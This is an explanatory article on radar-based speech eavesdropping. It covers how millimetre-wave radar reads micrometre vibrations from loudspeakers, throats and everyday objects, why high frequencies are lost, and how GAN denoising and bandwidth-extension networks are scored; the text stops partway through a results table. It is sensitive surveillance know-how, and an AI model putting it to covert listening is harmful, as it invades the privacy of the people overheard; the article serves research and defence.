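# Neural-network denoising in radio-based speech eavesdropping

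## How can a radio reflection carry speech?

Radio-based speech eavesdropping recovers spoken words from radio waves that have bounced off a vibrating surface. Speech makes nearby objects vibrate, usually by a few micrometres or less, and a radar some distance away can measure the vibration. Security researchers class this as a side channel, meaning a physical by-product that unintentionally reveals information. The raw measurement is noisy and lacks most of the higher frequencies of speech, so researchers pass it through neural networks, which estimate the clean signal (denoising), predict the high frequencies that the radar missed (bandwidth extension) and in some systems turn the result into text.

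### From air pressure to phase

Sound is a rapid rise and fall of air pressure. A steady tone raises and lowers the pressure at a single rate, while speech is a changing mixture of many such tones. When the pressure wave reaches an object, it pushes with a force equal to the pressure times the exposed area, and a thin or light object moves slightly. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat such an object as an elastic membrane and derive that its movement at each frequency is proportional to the sound pressure at that frequency. If the pressure doubles, the surface moves twice as far at the same frequency. Because of this proportionality, the movement of a cardboard box can carry information about a nearby conversation. *Laser Meager Listener* (2023), a study of eavesdropping with laser beams that measure vibration, starts from the same proportionality.

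How far the surface moves for a given pressure depends on the object's mass, stiffness and damping. The response peaks at the object's natural frequency and falls above it, which is one reason the radar loses high frequencies. In open air, sound pressure drops roughly in inverse proportion to the distance from the source, so an object twice as far from the talker moves about half as much.

A radar sends out a radio wave and compares the echo with what it sent. Millimetre-wave radars, the type used in cars and motion sensors, use waves a few millimetres long. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a primer from the chip maker Texas Instruments, gives a few centimetres as the smallest separation at which such a radar can tell two objects apart. That is far too coarse for speech. But once the radar has isolated the echo from one object, it can detect far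 smaller movements by tracking the echo's phase, which is the wave's position within its cycle.

The relation is short:

phase change = 4π × displacement ÷ wavelength

The factor of 4π comes from the wave's round trip. When the surface moves away, the wave travels the extra distance both out and back, so its path grows by twice the displacement. Each extra wavelength of path shifts the phase by 2π radians, so a displacement of one wavelength shifts it by 4π.

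A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 3.9 mm. If a surface moves by one micrometre, the phase of the reflection shifts by 4π × 0.001 mm ÷ 3.9 mm, or about 0.0032 radians (0.18 degrees). If the surface vibrates 200 times a second, the phase oscillates at the same rate, so a plot of phase against time is a crude sound recording.

In *Experimental Analysis of Accuracy and Precision in Displacement Measurement* (2025), engineers at Analog Devices and Sakura Tech tested how well a radar for machine monitoring could measure such small movements. They aimed it at an industrial shaker that vibrated by known amounts, from about 15 micrometres down to 0.02. The readings tracked the true movement very closely at 700 vibrations a second (a fit of 0.99, where 1 is perfect) and less closely at 1,600 (0.80). Filtering out low-frequency noise raised the fits to 1.00 and 0.97. In a separate test with no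 movement, the largest error was 0.36 degrees, equivalent to 1.9 micrometres and nearly twice the movement in the example above. Much of that error was a steady offset, which matters less for speech because speech lies in the rapid changes of phase. Still, a shaker moving at one known frequency is much easier to measure than a paper bag vibrating from conversation.

Random noise is the harder problem. Engineers measure it with the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal relative to that of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the signal. *WaveEar* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system for sensing speech at the throat, gives a formula for the error that noise causes in a phase reading. At 20 dB, the top of the range it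 gives as typical for a radio echo, the error is about 4 degrees, over twenty times the phase shift from a one-micrometre movement. A radar can average many readings to reduce the error, but only to a limited extent when the signal changes hundreds of times a second.

### Which surfaces researchers have measured

A loudspeaker is the easiest target because its diaphragm is built to vibrate. In *RadarVox*, a set of paired radar and microphone recordings, Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) describe a loudspeaker's vibration as stronger and mechanically steadier than a human throat's, and they used a loudspeaker to check their processing before recording any people. Much of the published work uses only loudspeakers, playing recordings of people reading aloud. These tests apply directly to conference calls and smart speakers, but they are much weaker evidence about eavesdropping on two people talking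 in a room.

*mmSpy* (Basak and Gowda, 2022) showed that a radar can pick up the weaker vibrations of a phone's earpiece, the small loudspeaker held to the ear. The trade site All About Circuits reports that these vibrations measure about 7 micrometres and spread through the whole body of the phone. By the relation above, a movement of 7 micrometres would shift the phase of a 77 GHz echo by about 1.3 degrees.

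The skin of the throat moves differently from the air outside the mouth. Speech begins when the vocal folds open and close, which breaks the airflow into pulses. The tongue, lips and jaw then shape those pulses into recognisable sounds. The neck vibrates with the vocal folds, so a radar aimed at it picks up this vibration before most of the shaping. *A Speech Production Model for Radar* (Lenz, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested this account on 66 people. It estimated how their vocal folds had moved by mathematically removing the effect of the vocal tract from ordinary microphone recordings. The radar signal matched that estimate more closely than it matched the microphone recording. According to the paper, radar is reliable only for voiced sounds such as vowels. In an unvoiced sound such as "s" or "f", the vocal folds stay open and the neck has no regular vibration to measure.

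The loudspeaker, the earpiece and the throat are direct surfaces because each is itself a source of the sound. A secondary surface is a nearby object that the sound shakes. Wang and colleagues used paper bags, calendars and cardboard boxes. *ICASSP 2026 Radar Acoustic Speech Enhancement (RASE) Challenge* (Tan, Reju and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to restore speech that a radar had captured through glass, in which speech was harder to restore from a secondary surface. Contestants worked on two sets of recordings, one from a loudspeaker's diaphragm and one from a thin foil near the loudspeaker. All eight ranked teams scored lower on the foil, and the winner's combined score fell from 0.41 to 0.30.

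### How this differs from a bug or a wiretap

A hidden microphone records air pressure, so someone must put it where the sound is or take over a device already there. A radar measures movement, and its waves pass through many non-metallic barriers that block sound, so it can stay outside the room. Ordinary background noise also degrades a radar echo far less than a microphone recording. According to Newsio (2022), the mmSpy researchers say their method works even when nearby people and microphones can't pick up the call.

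Someone intercepting a call takes the signal in transit, or from software on the phone, and has to deal with whatever encryption protects it. The radar works after the phone has decrypted the call and turned it into sound. However, the earpiece plays only the other person's side of the conversation.

An eavesdropper may still need access to the room. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, assume in their attack scenario that a suitable vibrating material is already in position indoors, so somebody must have put it there unless the room happens to contain it. Wang and colleagues avoid that assumption by using everyday objects. They describe their attack as passive and undetectable because it relies on no device in the room, but a radar, unlike a microphone, transmits its own signal into the space.

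### From video to generative networks

Before any of this radar work, laser microphones recovered sound by bouncing a beam off a vibrating surface. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) then showed in *The Visual Microphone* that sound could be recovered with a camera instead of a laser. They filmed objects such as a bag of chips and a potted plant with high-speed video, measured the tiny motions in the picture, and partially recovered the music or speech that had caused them. Both methods rely on light, so an eavesdropper cannot use them through a wall.

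In 2015 Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Acoustic Eavesdropping through Wireless Vibrometry*, recovered loudspeaker sound from the disturbance it caused in radio signals, at up to 5 metres and with a soundproof wall in between. In one method, they sent a radio wave at the loudspeaker and measured the reflection. In the other, they sent nothing and received the signal from a Wi-Fi transmitter in the same device, which the loudspeaker's vibrations had altered. They used no neural network, only filtering, averaging and the combination of several antennas. A person breathing nearby had little effect, but a person walking about degraded the result considerably.

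Wei and colleagues worked in the Wi-Fi band, where the wavelength is about 12 cm. By the phase relation, a one-micrometre movement there produces a shift of only about 0.006 degrees, some thirty times less than at 77 GHz. This largely explains why later researchers moved to millimetre waves. Radio sensing of speech began before 2015. Lenz and colleagues cite work from 1998 that used low-power electromagnetic sensors to measure the movements of speaking. The 2015 paper by Wei and colleagues added a systematic study of the method as an attack.

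WaveEar introduced neural networks to this work in 2019. Xu and colleagues designed it to help voice assistants work in loud places such as airports, where microphones perform poorly, not to eavesdrop. They converted the radar signal from the throat into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency has at each moment. They then trained a network to turn it into the spectrogram of the matching voice recording, which a final step converted into sound. The 21 participants in their test all read the same five passages, according to the dataset survey in the RadarVox paper, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a network handles words that were not in its training data.

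More recent systems often use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces speech and a discriminator network learns to tell it from real recordings. The two train against each other until the generator's output closely resembles real speech. Han and colleagues used a GAN in their 2025 system, mmSpeech, and trained it to work without any earlier recording of the victim's voice. In February 2026, Karani, Chittem and colleagues applied a GAN to signals captured through glass at signal-to-noise ratios between −5 and −1 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech (*mmWave Radar Aware Dual-Conditioned GAN for Speech Reconstruction*).

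Filtering can only keep or discard what the radar measured, but a generator can also add to it. The generator's training rewards additions that sound like speech, even if nobody said them, so a good-sounding result is less reliable evidence of what was said.

### How researchers score the result

The most direct score is word error rate. A speech recogniser, a model that turns audio into text (OpenAI's Whisper is a common choice), transcribes the recovered audio, and the researchers compare the transcript with what the speaker actually said:

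word error rate = (substituted + missing + inserted words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "The board will meet on Friday to approve the sale", and the recogniser returns "The board will meet Monday to approve the new sale". It has dropped "on", replaced "Friday" with "Monday" and inserted "new". Three errors in ten words make a word error rate of 30%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

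Word error rate counts all errors equally. Dropping both instances of "the" from a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 20% but preserves the meaning, while changing "approve" to "reject" gives a rate of only 10% and reverses it. The rate also depends on the whole chain of radar, network and recogniser, so a better recogniser can lower it without any change in the signal.

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) and its extended version, ESTOI, estimate how understandable speech is without transcribing it. A program aligns the recovered audio with the original, cuts both into short segments and computes how closely the rise and fall of energy matches across the frequency bands. Both scores run from about 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. The two calculations differ, so a STOI score can't be compared directly with an ESTOI score, and a score of 0.5 on either doesn't mean that a listener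 would understand half the words.

Other measures assess how good the speech sounds. A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating listeners give the audio, usually from 1 to 5. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), designed for telephone networks, is computed by comparing the audio with the original, and ranges from about 1 to 4.5. DNSMOS uses a neural network to predict the rating listeners would give. It is convenient because it needs no original recording, but without one it can't detect a wrong word. Some papers add mel-cepstral distortion, which measures the distance between the spectral shapes of the recovered and original speech, where lower is better.

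Whether speech is pleasant and whether its words are correct are separate questions, and the two kinds of score can part company. The contest that Tan and colleagues ran gives several examples. These are the results of five of its teams, beside the organisers' own baseline system:

| System | DNSMOS (predicted quality) | ESTOI (estimated intelligibility) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 2.650 | 0.248 |
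| 2nd place | 2.338 | 0.262 |
| Baseline | 1.436 | 0.166 |
| 6th place | 2.040 | 0.157 |
| 7th place | 2.121 | 0.163 |
| 8th place | 1.449 | 0.026 |

The sixth and seventh teams made the speech sound much better than the baseline but, if anything, slightly less intelligible. The eighth team matched the baseline on predicted quality, but its intelligibility score was close to zero. The winner scored higher than the runner-up on sound quality but lower on intelligibility. The organisers did not measure word error rate, so their results do not show how many words each system got right.

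## What does the radar fail to capture?

A radar recording of speech is rarely intelligible before a neural network processes it. When Han and colleagues measured a film vibrated by a loudspeaker, the unprocessed signal had a STOI of 0.43. The throat recordings that Xu and colleagues made for RadarVox scored only about 0.10, compared with 0.60 for noisy microphone audio. Much of the loss is mechanical, because the radar can only measure movement and a surface moves far less at high frequencies than at low ones. Noise also masks much of the remaining signal.

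### How a surface loses the high frequencies

The simplest useful model treats the surface as a mass on a spring, with some damping to absorb energy. Sound pushes the mass back and forth. Han and colleagues give the size of the resulting movement as:

displacement = force ÷ √[(stiffness − mass × ω²)² + (damping × ω)²]

Here ω is 2π times the frequency. The membrane equation that Wang and colleagues use for paper bags and cardboard boxes leads to a formula of the same form.

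At low frequencies the stiffness term dominates, and the surface moves by the same amount whatever the frequency. At the natural frequency the stiffness and mass terms cancel, so the movement peaks and only damping limits it. Well above the natural frequency the mass term dominates and the formula simplifies to force ÷ (mass × ω²), so doubling the frequency cuts the displacement to a quarter. The displacement falls because the force reverses so often that the mass has little time to travel in either direction.

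Suppose sound pushes a surface equally hard at 500 Hz and at 4 kHz, both well above the surface's natural frequency. Displacement then falls with the square of frequency, so the surface moves 8² = 64 times less at 4 kHz, a loss of about 36 dB. If it moves by one micrometre at 500 Hz, the phase of a 77 GHz radar echo shifts by 0.18 degrees. At 4 kHz it moves by 16 nanometres, and the phase shifts by less than 0.003 degrees.

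Most real surfaces have several resonances, so the response falls unevenly as frequency rises. A light, stiff surface has a higher natural frequency and keeps more of the upper range. However, assuming equal force at all frequencies overstates the high-frequency vibration, because speech has less energy at high frequencies. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) puts the energy above 5 kHz at 20 to 40 dB below that of the low-frequency part. High frequencies also fade faster in air.

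A microphone largely avoids the mechanical loss because it is designed to respond evenly to pressure across frequencies. The radar suffers the loss even when it points straight at a loudspeaker, because the diaphragm needs to move less at higher frequencies to produce the same pressure. *EveGuard* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of a software defence against this kind of eavesdropping, describes the displacement as roughly inversely proportional to frequency, which would mean a loss of 18 dB between 500 Hz and 4 kHz. The textbook model of a small loudspeaker, in which pressure follows the diaphragm's acceleration, gives the full 36 dB.

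Chang and colleagues played speech and sweeping tones near a sheet of tinfoil and recorded its vibration by radar. The response was strong below 1 kHz, but above 2 kHz the signal-to-noise ratio fell to nearly 0 dB. Varying the radar's sampling rate made little difference. Ozturk, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *RadioMic*, an early system for recovering sound from everyday objects, and report that those objects lost all frequencies above 2 kHz.

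In the recordings from the 2026 through-glass challenge, Karani and colleagues similarly found that the most reliable energy lay below 1 kHz, with noise dominating most of the range above. They put the share of energy below 1 kHz at about 75% for the loudspeaker's diaphragm and 50% for the foil. The foil's lower figure probably reflects more noise in the upper bands rather than more speech. The recordings contain nothing above 4 kHz, because Tan and colleagues supplied them at 8,000 samples a second and a digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

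### Which speech sounds disappear

Vowels survive best because they are loud, last longer than most consonants, and have much of their energy below 1 kHz. Even so, some become hard to tell apart. The vowels in "see" and "sue" both have a first resonance near 300 Hz and differ mainly in the second, which for a typical man is around 2.3 kHz in "see" and 0.9 kHz in "sue".

The radar captures consonants less well because listeners identify many of them by higher frequencies. Yoon and Morgan (2022), in *Dichotic spectral integration range for consonant recognition in listeners with normal hearing*, list the frequency region that matters most for each of 14 consonants. To find a region's lower edge, they let in progressively higher frequencies until recognition jumped. For "ka", recognition rose from 40% to 90% when the cutoff moved from 1.4 to 1.5 kHz. To find the upper edge, they removed frequencies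 from the bottom up until recognition fell sharply. One woman spoke all the syllables, so the exact edges would differ for other voices.

| Syllable | Region that identifies the consonant |
|---|---|
| "ma" | 0.5–1.3 kHz |
| "va" | 0.6–1.4 kHz |
| "ka" | 1.4–2.0 kHz |
| "sha" | 2.0–3.7 kHz |
| "ta" | 3.0–7.4 kHz |
| "sa" | 3.9–7.8 kHz |

A radar that works well up to 1 kHz and poorly above 2 kHz would capture most of what identifies "m" and "v", some of what identifies "k", and very little of what identifies "sh", "t" or "s". The frequencies that identify "t" and "s" are mostly above 4 kHz, the upper limit of the challenge recordings. Consonants are also brief. In Yoon and Morgan's data, the part of "ta" that identifies the "t" lasts about 20 milliseconds, which leaves few readings to average.

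Telephone researchers have long studied what listeners make of such a signal. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants* (Miller and Nicely, 1955), five women took turns reading nonsense syllables while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. Each syllable was one of 16 consonants followed by "ah", and each test condition produced 4,000 answers. When the researchers kept only frequencies between 200 and 1,200 Hz, with little added noise, the listeners got about 57% of the consonants right.

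Listeners could still tell voiced consonants from unvoiced ones ("b" from "p") and nasal ones from the rest, but they could no longer tell reliably where in the mouth the speaker had made the sound. They heard a spoken "t" as "p" 91 times, as "t" 83 times and as "k" 68 times. They would have separated "pin" from "bin", but not reliably from "tin" or "kin". However, they rarely confused "m" with "n".

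These were isolated syllables. In a real sentence, context would settle many of the doubtful cases, but it helps least with names, numbers and unexpected words, which may be what an eavesdropper most wants.

### What listeners need

Early tests at Bell Laboratories, reviewed by Monson and colleagues, found about 95% accuracy for speech cut off at 4 kHz, which is part of the reason telephone networks use a band from 300 to 3,400 Hz. Han and colleagues cite a similar figure, a loss of about 10% in intelligibility with a 4 kHz cutoff, and place the most important information between 500 Hz and 4 kHz. The radar's 4 kHz ceiling alone would therefore reduce intelligibility only modestly. More of the damage comes from the weak signal between 1 and 4 kHz, which includes the range where Chang and colleagues note that human hearing is most sensitive, 1.6 to 4 kHz.

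Lower cutoffs do much more harm. Monson and colleagues describe a test in which listeners heard only the frequencies below 800 Hz and identified 44% of the consonants. When the experimenter added back everything above 3.15 kHz, still leaving out the middle, the score rose to 92%. The test had only three listeners and one talker, but it shows how much of the information in speech is repeated across frequencies. People can do without the middle of the range if they still hear the top, but a radar usually loses both. *Sound frequency affects speech emotion perception*, a study of people with impaired pitch perception, reports that a sharp cutoff near 500 Hz preserves most of the melody and rhythm of speech but makes the words unintelligible.

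Engineers combine such results in the speech intelligibility index, the modern form of an older measure, the articulation index. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Recognizing Monosyllabic Words* gives the formula:

index = sum over all frequency bands of (importance of the band × audibility of the band)

The importance weights add up to 1, and audibility runs from 0 to 1. A band that noise hides completely adds nothing to the index, however important it is. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the articulation index below 50% for speech cut off at 2 kHz. At that level, people can usually still follow well over half of an ordinary sentence because context helps them.

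The weights also depend on the language and the test material. *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function*, a comparison of 22 hearing measures, cites a result in which frequencies around 2 kHz mattered most for sentences in steady noise. But for a standard set of Korean sentences, 60% of the importance lay below 1,778 Hz. A radar's losses may therefore be less damaging for some kinds of speech than the English consonant tests suggest.

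### Noise, clutter and movement

Most of those listening tests used clean speech with some frequencies removed, but radar recordings have noise as well as missing frequencies. In the challenge recordings, the noise is stronger than the speech overall (a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 to −1 dB), and the ratio is likely to be worse in the upper bands because speech energy is concentrated at low frequencies.

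Noise at this level wouldn't make speech unintelligible by itself. In another of Miller and Nicely's conditions, listeners heard nearly the full range of frequencies, with noise at four times the power of the speech, and still identified a little under half of the consonants correctly. A radar listener hears that much noise and only a narrow band of frequencies.

Some of the noise comes from the radar itself. Han and colleagues observed that this noise tends to be stronger at higher frequencies, where the vibration is weakest. They also found brief spikes at regular intervals, which could swamp the vibration if not removed. They attribute the spikes to power fluctuations as the radar pauses between bursts of transmission. Wang and colleagues found hardware noise at low frequencies too, where it overlaps the speech. Because this noise is fairly steady, a program can estimate it from the pauses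 between words and subtract it.

The vibrations are also weak, which makes all this worse. Ozturk and colleagues cite movements of less than 10 micrometres for aluminium foil with a source sound of about 85 dB. Ordinary speech is much quieter, around 62 dB at 60 cm in one study that Monson and colleagues review. Displacement is proportional to pressure, so a drop of 23 dB makes the movement about 14 times smaller, or less than 0.7 micrometres.

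Reflections from objects that are not vibrating cause a different kind of error. A radar separates echoes by distance, but it combines echoes from about the same distance into one measurement. Each echo can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its strength and whose direction is its phase, and the radar measures only the sum of these arrows. Suppose a wall's echo is nine times as strong as the target's and points the same way. When a small vibration turns the target's arrow, the sum turns only a tenth as much, so the vibration appears to be a tenth of its actual size.

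Wang and colleagues found that sound slightly disturbs even supposedly static objects, such as the wall, so the background during speech differs from the background during silence. The usual correction is to work out the length and direction of the wall's arrow and subtract it, but this leaves an error because the arrow doesn't stay quite fixed.

People in the room are another source of interference. If someone's chest or head moves by a millimetre, the phase of its echo shifts by about 185 degrees, a thousand times the shift from a one-micrometre vibration. A filter can remove most body movement because it is slow, but sudden movements also produce signals at speech frequencies. Ozturk and colleagues distinguish body movement from vibration by checking for symmetry, since a vibrating surface moves equally towards and away from the radar, while a person usually moves mainly in one direction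 at a time.

Movement is hardest to separate from speech vibration when the target is a throat, because the vibrating skin is attached to a moving head. A more basic limitation is that the shape of the mouth plays no part in the model of neck vibration that Lenz and colleagues tested. Under that model, if the vocal folds moved identically for "see" and "sue", even a perfect radar would measure the same neck vibration for both vowels. The sound that reaches a paper bag on the table has already been shaped by the mouth, but it moves the bag only faintly.

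### Two tasks for a network

These losses leave a neural network with two tasks, the first of which is denoising. Below about 1 kHz, the surface moved with the speech, and the radar recorded that movement mixed with noise and clutter. The network is estimating movement that the radar measured, and its estimate can be accurate or inaccurate, like any reading of a faint signal.

The second task is bandwidth extension. Karani and colleagues describe theirs as effectively stretching speech from 1 kHz to 4 kHz, so the radar provides little reliable measurement for three quarters of the output range. The network has to infer those higher frequencies from the low ones and from what it learned about speech in training. The inference is often sound because the parts of a voice are related. A vowel's pitch, for example, determines the spacing of its overtones across the whole range. But where the measured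 frequencies fit "pin", "tin" and "kin" equally well, the network can only produce whichever word its training makes most likely.

The boundary between the tasks is gradual. Between 1 and 2 kHz, the noise may contain a trace of real vibration, and how much of it the network uses will vary with the surface, the distance and how loudly the person talks.

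## What do the neural networks do to the signal?

Most systems perform denoising and bandwidth extension one after the other on the radar signal's spectrogram, then convert the result into an audio waveform. Some researchers build a separate network for each step, while others train the whole chain together.

### From a noisy picture to a playable sound

A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, with time along the horizontal axis and frequency along the vertical, so a network can process it much like a greyscale photograph. In clean speech, a vowel appears as a stack of thin horizontal bands, one for each overtone of the voice, and an "s" appears as a diffuse patch near the top. The RASE Challenge's *Problem Statement*, written for the 2026 through-glass contest, shows clean and radar spectrograms side by side. In the radar spectrogram from the foil, noise almost hides the speech.

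Masking is one way to clean such a picture. For each cell of the grid, the network estimates what share of the energy is speech and scales the cell down accordingly. This works where the radar measured some speech, but it can't add an "s" where the radar measured none. The network needs mapping for that, which produces new values for the cells instead of scaling the old ones. *Throat and acoustic paired speech dataset for deep learning-based speech enhancement* (2025) draws this distinction for throat microphones, which touch the neck and miss sounds such as "s" and "f" for much the same reason as a radar aimed at the neck. Denoising can use either approach, but bandwidth extension needs mapping.

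The last step is hard because a spectrogram records the energy of each frequency but not its phase (the phase of the sound, not of the radar's wave), and a program needs both to build a waveform. In RadioMic, Ozturk and colleagues combined the network's cleaned-up energies with the phase of the noisy radar signal, so some noise stayed in the result. More recent systems use a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram and has learned from real speech how the frequencies usually fit together.

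### What a network learns from paired recordings

Each training example pairs a radar recording with a clean recording of the same words. A program feeds the radar recording to the network, measures how far the output is from the clean version, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of adjustments, the network has learned how a particular radar and surface distort sound. It has also learned patterns in speech, for example that overtones are evenly spaced and that a burst of high-frequency noise often comes before a vowel. In a new room, the network can still use what it learned about speech, though what it learned about a particular surface, such as a sheet of foil, may no longer apply.

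The networks have little material to learn from, as the contest data show. Liu, Shen and colleagues, who describe the winning system in *RADARNet*, put the training set at about 18.7 hours. The loudspeaker and foil recordings share the same clean speech, so the set has only about nine and a half hours of distinct speech, judging by the number of clips and their average length in the paper by Karani and colleagues. All of it comes from people reading audiobooks aloud.

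The two recordings in a pair also have to line up in time. The radar and the microphone run on separate clocks, which never keep exactly the same rate. If the rates differ by one part in ten thousand, the recordings are 6 milliseconds apart after a minute, which is longer than a full cycle of a 200 Hz tone. The network then learns from examples that pair the vibration at one moment with the sound from another.

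Liu and colleagues found the raw radar signal too noisy to align reliably with the microphone recording, so they aligned the recording with the network's denoised output instead and repeated the alignment as training went on. Better denoising made the alignment more accurate, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

In related work on ordinary audio, *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement*, Fu, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to remove room echo. Sound takes some 5 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the talker to the microphone, so the echoing recording lags behind the clean one. Networks did worst when the researchers left this delay in the training pairs, and best when they shifted the clean recording to match. Most of the trouble came from this delay rather than from the difficulty of removing early echoes,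 which engineers had usually blamed.

### Why researchers also simulate radar recordings

Radar recordings are slow to collect because somebody has to speak or play every sentence in front of the radar. Ozturk and colleagues therefore trained RadioMic's network entirely on simulated radar sound. They made it from audiobook recordings, since ordinary speech recordings are plentiful, by weakening the frequencies that a vibrating surface would weaken and adding radar-like noise. They kept the real radar recordings for testing, so the network could not have done well by memorising them.

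Han and colleagues first trained mmSpeech's network on about 26,600 simulated samples and then adjusted it with roughly 1,900 real ones. Leaving out the simulated samples lowered STOI only from 0.80 to 0.79, according to their table of results (their text gives a drop of 0.11, which doesn't fit the table). However, they tested this on speakers whose voices were also in the real training data, and the extra variety from simulation probably matters more for unfamiliar voices.

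A network trained this way learns to undo simulated degradation, which omits some of what happens to a real signal. RadioMic's network was trained on many different surface responses, so it could correct any particular one only approximately. It greatly reduced the noise, but by one measure of spectral accuracy its output was further from the original speech than its input was.

### What each stage of RADARNet added

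RADARNet separates the two tasks cleanly. Its first stage suppresses noise, with the time alignment described above. Its second stage discards everything above 1 kHz and predicts those frequencies afresh from the cleaned-up low ones. Liu and colleagues measured the system at each point on the contest's validation set, recordings that they had kept out of training:

| System | ESTOI (estimated intelligibility) | DNSMOS (predicted quality) | PESQ (computed quality) |
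|---|---|---|---|
| Contest baseline | 0.153 | 1.279 | 1.198 |
| Denoising without alignment | 0.196 | 1.963 | 1.273 |
| Denoising with alignment | 0.214 | 2.558 | 1.356 |
| Denoising, alignment and restoration | 0.247 | 2.607 | 1.442 |

The baseline is a different network, not the untreated radar signal, so the first rise in ESTOI, from 0.153 to 0.196, shows that one denoiser is better than another. The later steps show the effect of each addition more clearly. Alignment raised ESTOI by 0.018 and restoration by a further 0.033. Predicted quality improved a lot with alignment but hardly at all with restoration.

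Restoration raises the estimated intelligibility, even though the second stage discards the upper three quarters of the frequency range, including any trace of real vibration the first stage had found there, and replaces it with a prediction. The prediction must therefore follow the rise and fall of the original speech more closely than the first stage's estimate did. This is plausible because the low frequencies show when a syllable starts and how strong it is, and the high frequencies largely keep the same rhythm. However, a correct rhythm of energy raises the ESTOI score, and a "t" in place of a "k" might lower it only slightly. Even the best score, 0.247, is low.

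### Why minimising average error blurs speech

Training a network to make its average error as small as possible sounds like the obvious thing to do. The trouble starts when several different sounds fit the measurement equally well. Suppose the low frequencies can't distinguish "tin" from "pin", and that one high-frequency cell of the spectrogram should have an energy of 10 if the word was "tin" and 0 if it was "pin". If the network outputs a value g for that cell, then

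average squared error = ½ × (10 − g)² + ½ × g²

If a spectrogram cell has an energy of 10 in one word and 0 in another equally likely word, predicting either value gives an average squared error of 50. Predicting 5 gives the minimum, 25, so training pushes the network towards 5, even though neither word has that energy. When this happens across thousands of cells, consonants become faint and blurred.

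Fu and colleagues state that a network that minimises squared error produces the average of all the clean signals that could lie behind the measurement, weighted by their probabilities. The less information the measurement contains, the closer the output is to an average of speech in general, which sounds muffled and unnatural. They also cite a result that a system avoiding this by picking one plausible signal at random, according to the probabilities, has on average twice the minimum squared error. In the example, picking "tin" or "pin" by a coin toss would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 the other half, so the average squared error would be 50, compared with 25 for the averaged output.

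Ozturk and colleagues trained RadioMic's network on squared error and found that it mostly produced empty signals when the input was very noisy. They attributed this to the network having learned to remove noise instead of restoring what the surface had weakened. Near-silence also gives a low squared error, because most cells of a speech spectrogram have little energy at any given moment.

The same arithmetic may explain why alignment improved RADARNet's predicted quality so much. If the clean recording is sometimes slightly early and sometimes slightly late, the safest output is an average over the possible positions, which smears sharp sounds over time.

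### What a discriminator changes

A discriminator penalises this kind of compromise. It gives each recording it receives, whether real or generated, a rating D. Han and colleagues and Karani and colleagues both use a standard version in which the two networks have these errors to minimise:

discriminator's error = (1 − D(real speech))² + D(generated speech)²

generator's error = (1 − D(generated speech))²

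The discriminator reduces its error by rating real speech near 1 and generated speech near 0. The generator reduces its error by producing speech that the discriminator rates near 1.

Real speech rarely has a half-strength "t", so the discriminator would soon give an energy of 5 in the example a low rating. The generator can get a high rating by moving the energy up to 10 or down to 0, since both are realistic, even though one of them is the wrong word. A discriminator that checks only realism therefore doesn't train the generator to choose "tin" over "pin".

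For this reason, researchers don't train on the discriminator's rating alone. Karani and colleagues also use the ordinary spectral error, which penalises the generator for drifting away from the original recording. They also compare the discriminator's internal responses to the generated speech with its responses to the matching real speech, which penalises realistic sounds in the wrong place. These checks keep the output close to the original speech where the measurement is informative, but elsewhere the generator still has to choose between equally likely words.

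Fu and colleagues propose dividing the work more strictly between two networks for ordinary audio. They train one network to minimise average error, freeze it, and then train a generator with a discriminator to add corrections to its output. They argue that because each part of the discriminator examines only a small region of the spectrogram, the generator is under almost no pressure to change regions that are already accurate and mostly corrects the blurred ones. This limits the damage the generator can do to speech that the first network got right, but it doesn't help the generator determine which word belongs in a region where the evidence is gone.

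Han and colleagues measured the discriminator's contribution to mmSpeech by training the system without one. STOI fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the speech sounded noticeably more mechanical to listeners. Removing the denoising module instead cut STOI to 0.67. In that system, then, most of the gain in intelligibility came from denoising the radar signal, and the discriminator mainly made the speech more pleasant to listen to.

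Realistic sound can make an error hard to notice. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) shows an example of ordinary speech processed by a generative network. The output sounds clean but contains meaningless speech-like sounds where the talker was silent. An automatic quality predictor still gave it 4.01 out of 5.

### RAD-GAN and its rivals

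RAD-GAN, built by Karani and colleagues, combines these ideas for the contest recordings. It starts with two versions of the same spectrogram, the noisy radar measurement and a cleaned-up copy from WaveVoiceNet, the network introduced with WaveEar in 2019. A small network called a fusion gate sets how much of WaveVoiceNet's correction to accept in each cell. Where the correction looks unreliable, the gate can use the measurement instead. A vocoder named HiFi-GAN then converts the fused spectrogram into a waveform and fills in the frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz.

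Three kinds of discriminator score the output during training. Two come from HiFi-GAN: one samples the waveform at regular intervals to check the repeating patterns that give a voice its pitch, and the other examines smoothed copies of the waveform for structure over longer stretches. Karani and colleagues added a third, which scores patches of the spectrogram, because they thought waveform checks alone were less reliable when the phase is badly damaged and training data are scarce.

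The table compares RAD-GAN with six other networks. The overall score in the last column is an average of four measures, two of them rescaled, and it gives more weight to the foil recordings than to the easier loudspeaker recordings. It is not an intelligibility score. DiffWave and CDiffuSE are diffusion models, which are explained below.

| Network | ESTOI | DNSMOS | PESQ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
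| RAD-GAN | 0.190 | 2.688 | 1.310 | 0.333 |
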